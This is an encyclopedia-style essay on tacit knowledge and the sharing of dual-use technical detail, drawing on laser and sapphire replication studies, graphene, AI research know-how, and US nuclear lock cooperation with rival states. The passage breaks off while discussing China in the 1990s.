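# Tacit knowledge and the sharing of dual-use technical detail in AI safety and security

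## What are tacit knowledge and dual-use technical detail?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that nobody has written down, or perhaps could write down, well enough for a reader to use it without practice or contact with someone who already has it. Explicit knowledge, its opposite, is what a competent reader can use from text, drawings, data or code alone. Dual-use technical detail is technical information that serves a protective or peaceful purpose but could also help someone cause harm. Mostly, philosophers and sociologists of science study tacit knowledge, while arms control and security specialists study dual-use detail. Both matter wherever specialists want to teach one another how to make a dangerous technology safer, as nuclear weapons scientists did during the Cold War and as people who try to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing accidents or reaching people who would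 misuse them do now.

### Polanyi's observation

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who emigrated to Britain and turned to philosophy, and is usually summarised by his remark that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (weapons of mass destruction), Dennis recounts that Polanyi had a political motive. He feared that states would take over the planning of science, and held that researchers' know-how was too personal for any state to possess, so only people who had practised research could manage science. Historians and sociologists of science adopted the concept whatever they thought of his politics.

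Riding a bicycle is an everyday example of tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that a cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still ride without difficulty. He explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole (focal awareness) and relies on many small muscular acts without attending to them (subsidiary awareness). She cannot be aware of the same movement in both ways at once, so if she turned her whole attention to the separate movements, her performance would break down.

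Polanyi accepted that people teach skills and that motion studies can identify some of the movements involved, which might seem to count against his view. He replied that a motion study reveals something the rider could already do but could not state, and that a pupil who masters the parts of a skill one by one still has to discover how to coordinate them. Teaching works only to the extent that the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry out the instructions, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher was unable to say.

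Recognition has the same structure. The lists of symptoms in medical textbooks are useless to students until they have learned to apply them at the bedside. Polanyi also gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated when he was shown pictures of Gold, a suspected accomplice, and recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking.

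What counts as tacit knowledge changes over time. Dennis gives a laboratory example, the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a technique for copying DNA. At first, a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands", the one person there with the training and experience to make the reaction work. Later the technique became standard and manufacturers built it into machines. A laboratory now buys the machine and trains its staff to run it, which is a different and much smaller skill.

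Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied the designers of nuclear weapons, define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Carrigan, 2007, *Learning to build the bomb*). This definition leaves room for tacit knowledge to become explicit, because it includes know-how that people could write down but haven't, as well as know-how that may be impossible to write down. The discussion of secrecy and sharing that follows depends on this distinction.

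### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins became interested in tacit knowledge while studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. His *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) distinguishes relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words with some effort. Collins explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, his reply to two reviewers of the book, that it remains unsaid for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or an expert may leave something out because they don't realise the learner needs to know it, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living there. The standard example is the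 rules of a language.

Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge could in principle become explicit but that collective knowledge cannot, "as far as we can foresee". In his view, no series of small steps from present science leads to an explanation of social life, but he does not rule out that some genius will explain it.

Real skills usually combine several kinds of tacit knowledge. Cycling, for example, requires both balance and a sense of how people behave on the road. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can do much of the work, but they cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because the people who eat bread set that standard. Technical fields have similar standards for which results are good enough to trust and which anomalies deserve a week's work.

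All three kinds of tacit knowledge also feel the same to a learner. Until someone states it, relational knowledge has to be learned through contact with a person who has it, just as bodily skill does. This is awkward for anyone guarding a secret, because a visitor who cannot get an apparatus to work may need years of practice or only one sentence of explanation, and neither the visitor nor the host can easily tell which.

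*Tacit & Explicit Knowledge* ties the word "explicit" to what somebody can explain. *tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) objects that this blurs the difference between a process in the world and a person's knowledge of that process. The objection seems right as far as it goes. Equations that explain how a bicycle stays upright do not describe what the rider knows, and nobody learns to ride by reading them. This weakens the claim that somatic knowledge can be made explicit, if "explicit" means that a reader could then perform the skill.

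It matters less for the practical question of how a technology spreads. Collins counts building a machine as one way of making knowledge explicit, because nobody would build a machine without being able to use it. A PCR machine may not contain what the technician with golden hands knew, but it lets a laboratory copy DNA without that knowledge. Judging how far the lack of a skill keeps a technology from spreading therefore requires asking both whether a reader could acquire the skill from a text and whether a newcomer could get the result without it.

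### Dual-use detail and information hazard

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which deals with AI systems that carry out research, describes scientific knowledge as commonly dual-use. It gives the example of a system that improves chemical synthesis, which may support the production of both medicines and toxic substances. Among other measures, it recommends proportionate controls on the release of exceptionally dangerous procedural information, but it also warns that excessive secrecy can obstruct international cooperation, public-health preparedness and independent safety research. Dual-use detail is hard to govern because releasing and withholding the same material can both cause harm.

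The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the related term "information hazard", defined it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He set aside false information, although it can also do harm. "Dual-use" describes what information can be used for, while "information hazard" describes the risk of spreading it, which depends on who might receive it and what they already have. A dual-use detail that every capable attacker already knows, for example, carries little further hazard.

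Drawing attention to a potent idea may add risk even when the idea is already public, which Bostrom calls an "attention hazard". An adversary has countless ways of doing harm to choose from, and a discussion of the worst ones shortens the search. Defenders who publish a careful ranking of their own weaknesses run this risk. Bostrom deliberately leaves undecided how such risks compare with the benefits of openness, since his paper catalogues possible harms and does not estimate how common or serious they are.

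### Four layers of a technology

To decide what may be shared about a technology, it helps to separate four layers of knowledge: the fact that it is possible, the general concept of how it works, the specifications, and the skill to make it work. Categories like "information about a weapon" or "information about a safeguard" are too broad for this decision.

Most of the reasons for keeping the layers apart come from Bostrom. He distinguishes an "idea hazard", which comes from a general idea without detailed specification, such as using fission to make a bomb, from a "data hazard", which comes from specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint. He adds that merely demonstrating that something can be done makes others more likely to try to repeat it. Dennis observes that the builders of the first atomic bomb had no assurance that it could be done, while everyone who has tried since has had it.

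Bostrom writes that a general idea may be all the guidance that "a suitably prepared developer" needs. Much of that preparation is skill, which the developer must have acquired somewhere else. Dennis makes the same point about newcomers to nuclear weapons. They may lack the know-how for the bomb itself, but they need both explicit and tacit knowledge in several older fields, from metallurgy to experimental physics.

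Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, is a harmless example of all four layers, because its discoverers wrote candidly about how hard it was to find.

*Possibility.* In the 1930s the physicists Landau and Peierls argued that strictly two-dimensional crystals would be unstable and could not exist. Geim and Novoselov write in *The rise of graphene* that scientists presumed until 2004 that no such material existed in a free state. The discovery of graphene overturned that presumption, and they pointed out that researchers could now use the same approach to investigate potentially hundreds of other two-dimensional crystals.

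The method for isolating graphene can be stated in one sentence: peel graphite repeatedly with adhesive tape until only the thinnest flakes remain, then look for one that is a single atom thick. Yet other groups had tried something similar, some earlier and some independently, and had found only flakes 20 to 100 layers thick. The rare single layers were hidden among thousands of thicker flakes. Scanning-probe microscopes were too slow for the search, and electron microscopes did not clearly show how many layers a flake had.

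*Specification.* The critical observation was that graphene becomes faintly visible under an ordinary optical microscope when it lies on a silicon wafer with a silicon dioxide coating of the right thickness. The standard coating in 2007 was 300 nanometres. At 315 nanometres, only 5 per cent thicker, a single layer could become completely invisible. A reader who knew the concept but not the right thickness might have peeled graphite for months and concluded that it produced no graphene.

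*Skill.* Knowing the number was not enough either. "Even knowing the exact recipe", Geim and Novoselov wrote, it took special care and perseverance to find graphene. The choice of starting graphite and the freshness and cleanliness of the surfaces could determine whether the search succeeded. The searcher also had to scan the wafer and pick out a faint contrast by eye, a small example of Polanyi's point that we can recognize a face without being able to say how.

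The layers overlap. The role of the oxide coating began as an idea and later became a number, so it could be classed as either. The boundary between specification and skill can also move. *Making graphene visible* (Blake 2007) explained why the sheets can be seen and how their visibility depends on the thickness of the coating and the wavelength of the light. With that theory and suitable colour filters, an experimenter could find graphene on practically any thickness of silicon dioxide, and on some other films too.

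Less than ten years after the discovery, *Rapid and reliable thickness identification of two-dimensional nanosheets using optical microscopy* (2013) turned part of the skill of judging thickness by eye into a standard chart. The experimenters started with flakes whose thickness they had measured with other instruments. They photographed the flakes at a fixed exposure, used software to measure the contrast between flake and background, and drew up the chart for sheets of 1 to 15 layers. A newcomer with a camera and the chart can read off a thickness that an experienced searcher once had to judge. Turning tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge in this way is called codification.

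### The problem of contact

The layers matter for security when the subject is a safeguard rather than graphene. Some protective ideas are useful even when shared only as concepts. For example, a state can describe a permissive action link, a lock that prevents the use of a nuclear weapon until someone enters the right code, without revealing how the lock fits inside the weapon. The listener's own engineers, if they are good enough, can work out the remaining details.

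Other protective methods depend on skill, which is hard to convey in writing. Dennis ranks the movement of skilled people above even training as a condition for passing on technical knowledge. But people who work side by side also learn incidental details of each other's work. A visitor who came to learn how to spot graphene would also see which graphite the host buys and how the host prepares the wafers. In a weapons laboratory, comparable details may be what the host most needs to protect. An AI company that taught another how to test a model's refusals against determined misuse would face the same difficulty, since its visitors could hardly learn the testing without seeing some of the attacks that had succeeded.

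The host cannot simply decide beforehand to share the protective part and withhold the rest. Because of mismatched saliences, an expert may not know which unstated fact the learner lacks. The expert may then leave out the fact that would have made the safeguard work, or mention, as too obvious to guard, the one that a weapon-maker or an attacker was missing. These may be the same fact, if knowing why a protective device fails also means knowing how to defeat it.

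Writing the skill down would avoid the visit and its unplanned disclosures, and the host could review the text before handing it over. But a text complete enough to replace the expert would work for any competent reader who obtained a copy, including people the host would never have admitted to the laboratory.

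## How does tacit knowledge spread in technical communities?

Much of what sociologists know about the spread of technical skill comes from watching laboratories try to copy one another. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed laboratories that were all trying to build the same new laser and asked each where it had learned how. He later said that he had already written the study when a referee told him its subject was tacit knowledge, so he had not chosen the case to fit Polanyi's idea.

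### Copying a laser

The TEA laser (short for "transversely excited atmospheric") is a carbon dioxide laser that runs at ordinary air pressure. In the late 1960s many laboratories tried to get more power from gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. None got beyond about half an atmosphere, because the electricity jumped through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved the problem in 1968 and kept the solution secret for two years. After Origin announced the laser, it looked easy to copy. It cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for equipment that a laser laboratory would already have, and someone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

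In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one. They were a defence laboratory he calls Grimbledon, another government laboratory and five university departments. He found them by asking each for the names of others. This method can miss people who work alone, so he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original articles. He found no others. He later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain.

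Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone. Several had tried, with a considerable literature to work from, including preprints and internal reports. Apart from Origin, the laboratories that got a laser working had learned from one that already had, through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between laboratories. Collins mapped twelve main transfers of know-how, and four of them involved someone working temporarily at another laboratory, for example as a visiting fellow or a student.

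Even a visit often wasn't enough. Laboratories sent someone to look at a working laser, failed to get their own to work, and then telephoned or went back. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed. One British group outside his sample built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

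Part of the trouble was that the experts did not understand their own device. One of its developers told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how it worked. A crucial detail could be something nobody had thought of as a choice, as in an example Collins gives in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The circuit diagram for the laser correctly showed a large capacitor connected to the top electrode, but circuit diagrams don't show how long the wires are. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen a complicated metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode. Someone with only the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the longer lead had too much inductance (resistance to a sudden change in current) for the laser to work.

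Rivalry slowed the spread of knowledge further. No laboratory refused a visit outright, but some scientists answered questions without volunteering anything. One said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". This works well against a visitor who does not know which details to ask about. The universities feared that larger laboratories would take their ideas and move faster. Grimbledon was far enough ahead to have little to fear, and it became the main source of help in Britain. When Collins deliberately told one laboratory about useful progress at another, the first did not try to make contact.

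Know-how mostly spread through existing ties. Six of the twelve transfers grew out of earlier exchanges on other subjects, and five more came through direct or indirect acquaintances. One North American link began because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the source laboratory. The only link that began with a letter to strangers was weak until student placements strengthened it.

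The study covers one device, and Collins admits that he chose a case that suited his argument, since few people in a new experimental field have learned the skills during their training. The laboratories that learned by contact could also read the papers, so his evidence shows that the papers were insufficient, but not that they contributed nothing. Contact with Origin was also not the only way to build the laser. Grimbledon and a French laboratory were at most six months behind Origin with the more advanced version, and Collins mentions them as a sign that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without the literature.

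The cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, spread in much the same way. Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on it, but Dennis writes that builders elsewhere often could not get theirs to work without help from one of Lawrence's students. Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron would work.

### The sapphire measurements

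For about 20 years, a group led by Vladimir Braginsky at Moscow State University reported measurements of the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire that Western laboratories could not match. Q expresses how slowly vibrations die away in a material, so a bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with the highest Q available, because they would add the least noise to a very faint signal. The Moscow group reported values up to 400 million at room temperature. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million, although groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how the Glasgow group finally succeeded.

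The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, makes it vibrate, and uses a laser to track how the vibration fades. Friction in the thread, slippage in the clamp and leftover air all drain energy and make the measured Q lower than the crystal's true Q, so most of the skill is in hanging the crystal.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and then a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. The Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending a piece of Russian sapphire that Checkhov had left behind, but never measured a Q above about 20 million. He came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week, including about 90 hours in the laboratory, the group measured a Q of more than 100 million. It measured a similar Q in a crystal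 grown in America. A member of the Glasgow group who had been present during Checkhov's visits later repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russians present.

### Five kinds of knowledge that pass in a visit

Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that a visit can pass on, and finds traces of four in the sapphire case.

*Concealed knowledge* is what the host could say but does not, either to protect a trick of the trade or because a journal has no room for it. The Glasgow group had been pumping air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each measurement. Checkhov pumped for half as long, accepting a poorer vacuum in trial runs and saving the best vacuum for the final ones. Hardly anyone would report the vacuum of a trial run in a paper, but the shortcut allowed many more trials, and success depended on doing many. Collins is unsure whether to count this as concealed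 knowledge or as *mismatched salience*, an unwitting omission.

The length of the thread raises the same doubt, though mismatched salience seems the better description. The Glasgow group had been using threads of similar length to those planned for full-size detectors. Checkhov used the shortest thread he could, because a short thread is less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. The Moscow group's book had a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a schematic.

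*Ostensive knowledge* has to be shown, pointed to or felt. The same book mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but it could not usefully put the right amount into words. The crystal wobbles with too much grease, and the thread sticks and slips with too little. One experimenter looked at the band of grease left on a crystal and told Collins there was probably not quite enough, which he could tell only from experience.

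Sometimes a visitor picks up an important habit from a host without either of them noticing. Collins calls this *unrecognised knowledge*. His 2000 working paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, gives the example of Stradivarius's varnish, which Stradivarius's apprentices learned to use long before anyone recognised why its characteristics mattered. Collins sees something similar in how the thread was greased in the sapphire work. Checkhov sometimes greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the habit and found by trial and error that some people's skin worked reliably, some only occasionally, and some not at all.

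The fifth kind, *uncognised knowledge*, includes command of a native language and so overlaps with collective tacit knowledge. It played no major part in the exchange between the Moscow and Glasgow groups, because both had already learned to think and talk as experimental physicists. A visitor from outside the field would have needed far more than a week to acquire it.

### Why trust came before replication

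The Glasgow group believed the Russian figure before anyone had demonstrated it to them. This was reasonable, because a group that fails to reproduce a difficult result cannot tell from the failure alone whether the result is wrong or its own technique is poor. How long it keeps trying depends on how strongly it believes the original claim. A physicist who had built helium-neon lasers told Collins that only someone who already knew they could work would have the patience to get one started.

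Before the visits, Western physicists had reasons both to believe and to doubt the Moscow group's result. It broke no physical law, and mistakes in this experiment usually make a reading too low. But one scientist described the technique as "black magic", and the Russians had let others think that they might have special crystals grown for military purposes. Western physicists also found it hard to judge a Russian research group's standing. The Caltech theorist Kip Thorne supported Braginsky, but one of the group's earlier results had led to a public disagreement with the American experimentalist Robert Dicke.

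A few days in Moscow convinced the Glasgow group that they could trust the Russians, because they saw how carefully the Russians worked. When the group later wrote to Checkhov about three weeks of failure, he looked through the Moscow notebooks and replied that the piece of sapphire he had left them was not as good as he had said. Collins remarks that in research on the paranormal, people would take such an excuse almost as disproof, but the Glasgow team kept their confidence in the Russians and carried on.

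After the successful visit, the Glasgow team's leader told Collins why he had trusted Checkhov, so hindsight may have affected his reasons. His group's persistence through months of poor results is better evidence of that trust. But trust alone could have misled the group, because faking the readings would have been very easy. The high reading from American-grown sapphire therefore mattered because it ruled out the possibility that the Russians merely had better crystals, which trust built over a week in Moscow could not do.

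Collins therefore recommends that experimenters report how hard a result was to get. In his invented example, a group writes that its first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven. A struggling reader would learn from such a sentence not to give up too early. So would someone copying a weapon, and a reviewer looking for sensitive specifications might well let the sentence through because it reveals no design.

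### Patents and factory output

Case studies show how know-how moves, but not how much the movement matters to whole industries. To find out, the economist William Kerr studied the ties between scientists who had settled in the United States and their countries of origin. In *Ethnic Scientific Communities and International Technology Diffusion* (2008), he matched the names on American patents against a database of ethnic names to estimate the size of each ethnic research community. Patent citations indicated that knowledge spread abroad through these communities.

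He then compared the strength of a country's ties to American research with its manufacturing output. A draft of *Ethnic Scientific Communities and International Technology Diffusion* reports an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.3, which means that 10 per cent stronger ties were associated with roughly 1 to 3 per cent more output. The effects were particularly strong in high-technology industries and among Chinese economies.

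Cause and effect could run the other way, since an industry that is already growing at home may send more of its engineers to America. Kerr dealt with this by using changes in American immigration quotas, which altered the size of the communities for reasons unconnected with factories abroad. This makes it much more credible that the ties themselves raised output, but it does not show that they did so by spreading tacit knowledge. Emigrant scientists can also pass on business contacts, money and news of opportunities, and a patent citation points to a document, which is explicit knowledge.

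More recently, Petralia, Kemeny and Storper (2023), in *The transformative effects of tacit technological knowledge*, used words and phrases in American patents from 1940 to 2020 to estimate how tacit each technology was. Before 1980, highly tacit inventions were spread as evenly as less tacit ones across inventors, organisations, scientific fields and regions, but afterwards they were not. The method is awkward because it estimates what inventors could not write down from what they did write. The study is also more about where tacit technologies come from than how they spread. Neither study follows individual people from one employer to the next, which a direct test of staff movement would require.

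### Tacit, or merely unwritten?

Some economists argue that a good deal of "tacit" knowledge is knowledge that nobody has found worth writing down, and that people would make it explicit if they had enough incentive. Writing instructions takes time, the readers may be few, and the writer may gain nothing by helping them. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to tacit knowledge in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, and criticised how their colleagues used the concept.

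The laser case largely supports the objection. An Origin scientist told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that its authors succeeded, but never enough to let anyone else do the same. Early papers on the laser served mainly to claim priority. Origin and another North American laboratory explained more when they had a commercial reason to, and gave engineers' drawings to the firms that had bought patent rights. A later journal article gave even more detail, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. The position of the capacitor took one sentence to explain once somebody had noticed that it mattered.

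Other parts of the case do not fit so well. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found the machining impossible. Another British laboratory shaped its electrodes roughly with templates and a file, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both succeeded completely. The source laboratory had written its knowledge down, but the precision of the equations misled the reader about what mattered. Collins estimates that talking to its neighbour could have saved a laboratory perhaps six months and £2,000.

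The firms with drawings also received continuing consultancy. An American university group that set out to follow the unusually detailed article first telephoned its authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, the group changed the electrode material and decided to have someone else machine the electrodes.

An economist could reply, probably correctly, that Origin might have found out which dimensions mattered if it had paid for enough experiments. But those experiments would have been new research into a device that its makers did not understand, and writing up the findings would have cost little by comparison. The objection therefore applies only to details that Origin's scientists knew and left out. A visitor could pick up some of the details they had not yet discovered by copying what the hosts did.

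Know-how that is unwritten only because nobody has had a reason to write it down can become a manual as soon as somebody does. This is a problem for anyone who relies on tacit knowledge to keep a technology from spreading. Collins also describes several ways difficult techniques become routine, including a "turnkey" version like the PCR machine.

### Know-how among AI researchers

The evidence on AI is much thinner, and most of it is testimony. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which draws lessons for AI from the history of atomic spying, suggests that choosing training data may involve tacit knowledge. It emphasizes research "taste", the sense of which problems are worth working on, and quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on how doctoral students acquire it. A student proposes a problem, watches the adviser's face, and learns something about the problem's importance and difficulty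 that the adviser might struggle to put into words. In Collins's terms, this is close to ostensive knowledge. The paper also reports AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's impression that advanced doctoral students at Berkeley had much better taste than beginners, and that professors had better taste still.

These accounts are plausible anecdotes from people who went through the training or watched others do so. Nobody quoted there measured taste or checked how it passed from one person to another. The paper leaves open whether the best researchers in the world have much better taste than their closest competitors. If they do, it argues, spies could help a lagging project less, since taste is hard to steal. Arranging for people to change employers would transfer more of it, if the new employer trusted them.

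Hiring, mentoring programmes and joint projects all put a learner beside someone who already has the skill, which is how the know-how for the laser and the sapphire measurements spread. They probably spread similar know-how in AI, such as when to abandon a training run. Collins's findings also suggest that a researcher with no former colleague or supervisor at a leading laboratory may be left out, like the laser builders who could only write to strangers.

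Technical reports resemble the early laser papers in that a company may want to show that it has done something without enabling its competitors to do it too. Even a candid report can leave out details needed to repeat the work, because its writers think of them as housekeeping. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who believes in progress through ever larger models but warns against underestimating "the amount of tweaking and special sauce" that repeating such work takes.

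Released code leaves less for the user to work out than a circuit diagram, which leaves the length of the wires to the builder. Code runs as written on suitable hardware, and the user need not know why a particular setting works. A released trained model leaves even less to work out, much like a finished laser. One British laboratory in Collins's study bought a TEA laser after failing to build one, so it had a working laser without learning how to make it. People who download a model likewise get its abilities without learning how to train it, though they may still need skill to adapt it or find its faults.

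Better evidence would require something like Collins's original method. An investigator could choose one training technique or safety test, find every group that tried to reproduce it, including those that failed, and ask each what it had read, whom it had called and whom it had hired. Collins's study was easier because everyone could see whether a laser worked. Success is similarly easy to check for many training techniques, because a model either reaches the reported score or does not.

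Safety research often lacks such a clear signal. When testers try to get a model to show a dangerous ability, which is called elicitation, and find nothing, the model may be harmless or the testers may be bad at the job. As with sapphire, clumsy work tends to produce a reading that is too low. The Glasgow physicists had a high figure from Moscow to aim at, which gave them a reason to keep changing the thread. A laboratory testing a new model usually has no such figure, so outsiders deciding whether to believe a reassuring result have to judge the testers. The Glasgow physicists could judge the Moscow team only by working beside them.

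## When is a general concept enough, and when must experts work together?

Rival nuclear powers rarely let their weapons scientists work side by side as the Moscow and Glasgow physicists did. Yet each has good reason to want the other's weapons to be safe and secure, since an accidental explosion or a launch by a rebellious officer could start a war that neither government wanted. In nuclear work, safety technology protects against accidental detonation, and security technology protects against unauthorised use. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why the United States helped some rivals with these technologies and refused others. He explains the difference by how much tacit knowledge a technology requires and how closely engineers have to integrate it with the weapon.

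### From simple switches to complex devices

A rival's engineers can build their own version of a simple device once they know the general concept. A complex device is harder to pass on because making it work takes more tacit knowledge. It is also more tightly integrated with the weapon, so specialists can hardly explain how to fit or test it without discussing the weapon itself.

The specialists therefore have to meet, and both governments have reason to fear this. The government giving help may reveal its designs, and the one receiving it has to describe its weapons to a rival that may use the meetings to look for weaknesses or may supply a device with a hidden fault. Ding argues that technical cooperation, meaning regular exchange between working specialists as distinct from talks between officials, can build enough trust to overcome these fears. Specialists who meet for years develop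 a common vocabulary and learn which questions the other side can safely answer.

If he is right, rivals can share a simple device with very little contact, but they will share a complex one only where technical cooperation is already strong. Even then, a government may refuse for other reasons.

Ding compares seatbelts with automatic emergency braking. A carmaker that has heard of the seatbelt can design one without knowing anything about the inventor's cars. Automatic emergency braking has to detect an obstacle, work out whether the car is about to hit it and apply the brakes in time, so it depends on the sensors, software and brakes of a particular car. To teach a competitor to make it work reliably, a company would probably have to send engineers, who would end up talking about how the company builds its cars.

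Permissive action links, or PALs, cover much of this range. The earliest were little more than coded switches, and an engineer can think of several ways to make one. But a simple lock offers limited protection against a thief with the time and tools to get around it. To make later PALs very hard to bypass, designers built the lock deep into the weapon's electronics, which required them to know the inside of the weapon well.

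Environmental sensing devices (ESDs) are complex for a similar reason. An ESD keeps a weapon from arming unless it senses the conditions of a normal delivery, such as the acceleration of a missile launch. The concept is simple to state, but a reliable ESD must distinguish a real flight from every accident that might resemble one, so its designers have to match it to the weapon and to the missile or aircraft that carries it.

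Ding compares four American cases. Three are attempts or requests to share with the Soviet Union, China and Pakistan. The fourth is the exchange on warhead safety and security that the United States and Russia began in the 1990s. The table arranges the cases by the complexity of the technology and the amount of technical cooperation.

| | Little technical cooperation | Strong technical cooperation |
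|---|---|---|
| **Simple technology** | Soviet Union, 1961–63: the United States shares the concept of the coded lock. Pakistan, 1998–2003: it supplies basic security equipment. | None of the four cases |
| **Complex technology** | China, 1990–99, and Pakistan, 1998–2003: it withholds PALs. | Russia, from 1994: the two sides exchange know-how. |

### The Soviet Union, 1961–63

The United States developed PALs for its own weapons. By 1960 it had stationed many nuclear weapons at allied bases in Europe, and members of Congress who toured the bases worried that little prevented someone without authority from using one. The Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew, who went with them, became an early advocate of the coded lock. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons assigned to NATO in Europe.

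An American lock could not prevent an unauthorised Soviet launch. In December 1962, about two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, spoke publicly about the new locks at an arms control symposium in Michigan. Anyone in Moscow who read the speech could learn that the locks existed and why the Americans wanted them. In 1963, American scientists raised the subject with Soviet colleagues at Pugwash, a series of conferences where scientists from both blocs discussed disarmament. The Pugwash (1963) proceedings record that year's meeting in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, from 20 to 25 September, and list both American and Soviet members on the continuing committee.

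Nobody had to visit a weapons laboratory or hand over a drawing, as Ding's theory predicts for a simple device. The speech also required almost no trust, because McNaughton revealed nothing about the inside of an American warhead and the Soviet government did not have to respond.

It is harder to say whether the concept was enough for Soviet engineers to act on. Later Soviet weapons did have coded locks, but the Soviet leadership had its own reasons for tightly controlling its officers, and its engineers could have thought of a lock without McNaughton's help. The case is good evidence that the United States was willing to share a concept with its main enemy at a very tense time, but weaker evidence that the sharing made Soviet weapons more secure.

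RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes the success with the Soviet Union partly to a different cause, a history of engagement, and says that the lack of such a history impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan. By 1963 scientists from the two blocs had been meeting at Pugwash conferences for six years, which may well have made the conversation in Dubrovnik easier. But the first disclosure was a public speech, which needs no such history, so RAND's explanation fits the later exchange with Russia better.

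### China, 1990–99

Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Chinese weapons scientists first asked for PALs about a decade before the period Ding studies. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of what he describes. The request again involved Agnew, who had also directed Los Alamos before leaving to run the company General Atomics. At a banquet in Washington in January 1979, the Chinese physicist Wang Ganchang asked Agnew what interested him. Agnew replied "defense science", not knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb.

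In the early 1980s Agnew became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. He walked through the tunnels, took home some rock cores for Los Alamos to analyse, and brought Washington a request for help with PALs. Officials at the Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories, refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not allow it. Agnew thought this was very short-sighted.

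Contact grew in the 1990s, though much of it was unusual. Five people from Los Alamos visited Lop Nur in June 1990, and Hecker writes that three of them worked in foreign intelligence analysis and that their hosts knew this. One of the three, Danny Stillman, made nine trips to China between the spring of 1990 and the summer of 1999, according to Coll (2001), in *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs*. Coll writes that Stillman saw nearly all of China's secret weapons facilities and collected the names of more than 2,000 scientists. FAS's *China's Nuclear Weapons* reports that the Central Intelligence Agency stepped in to block publication of a book Stillman later wrote about his visits. Access was unequal, and when Chinese weapons scientists came to the American laboratories in February 1994 and asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the 1990 visit, the Department of Energy refused.

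One man's nine trips to gather information did not amount to two teams working on the same device. Ding reports that the two sides were confused even about what a PAL was. He also says that a glossary for American and Chinese specialists was still under review in 1998, citing *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998), a report by a project manager at Sandia National Laboratories. Joint teams eventually finished such a glossary, the National Academies' *U.S.-Chinese Glossary of Nuclear Security Terms*.

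This confusion is a little surprising, because the scientists at Lop Nur had asked Agnew for PALs years earlier. Perhaps different people took part in the later talks. It may also be that the Chinese side understood the concept well enough to want PALs but lacked the know-how to choose a kind or to judge what fitting it to a weapon would involve.

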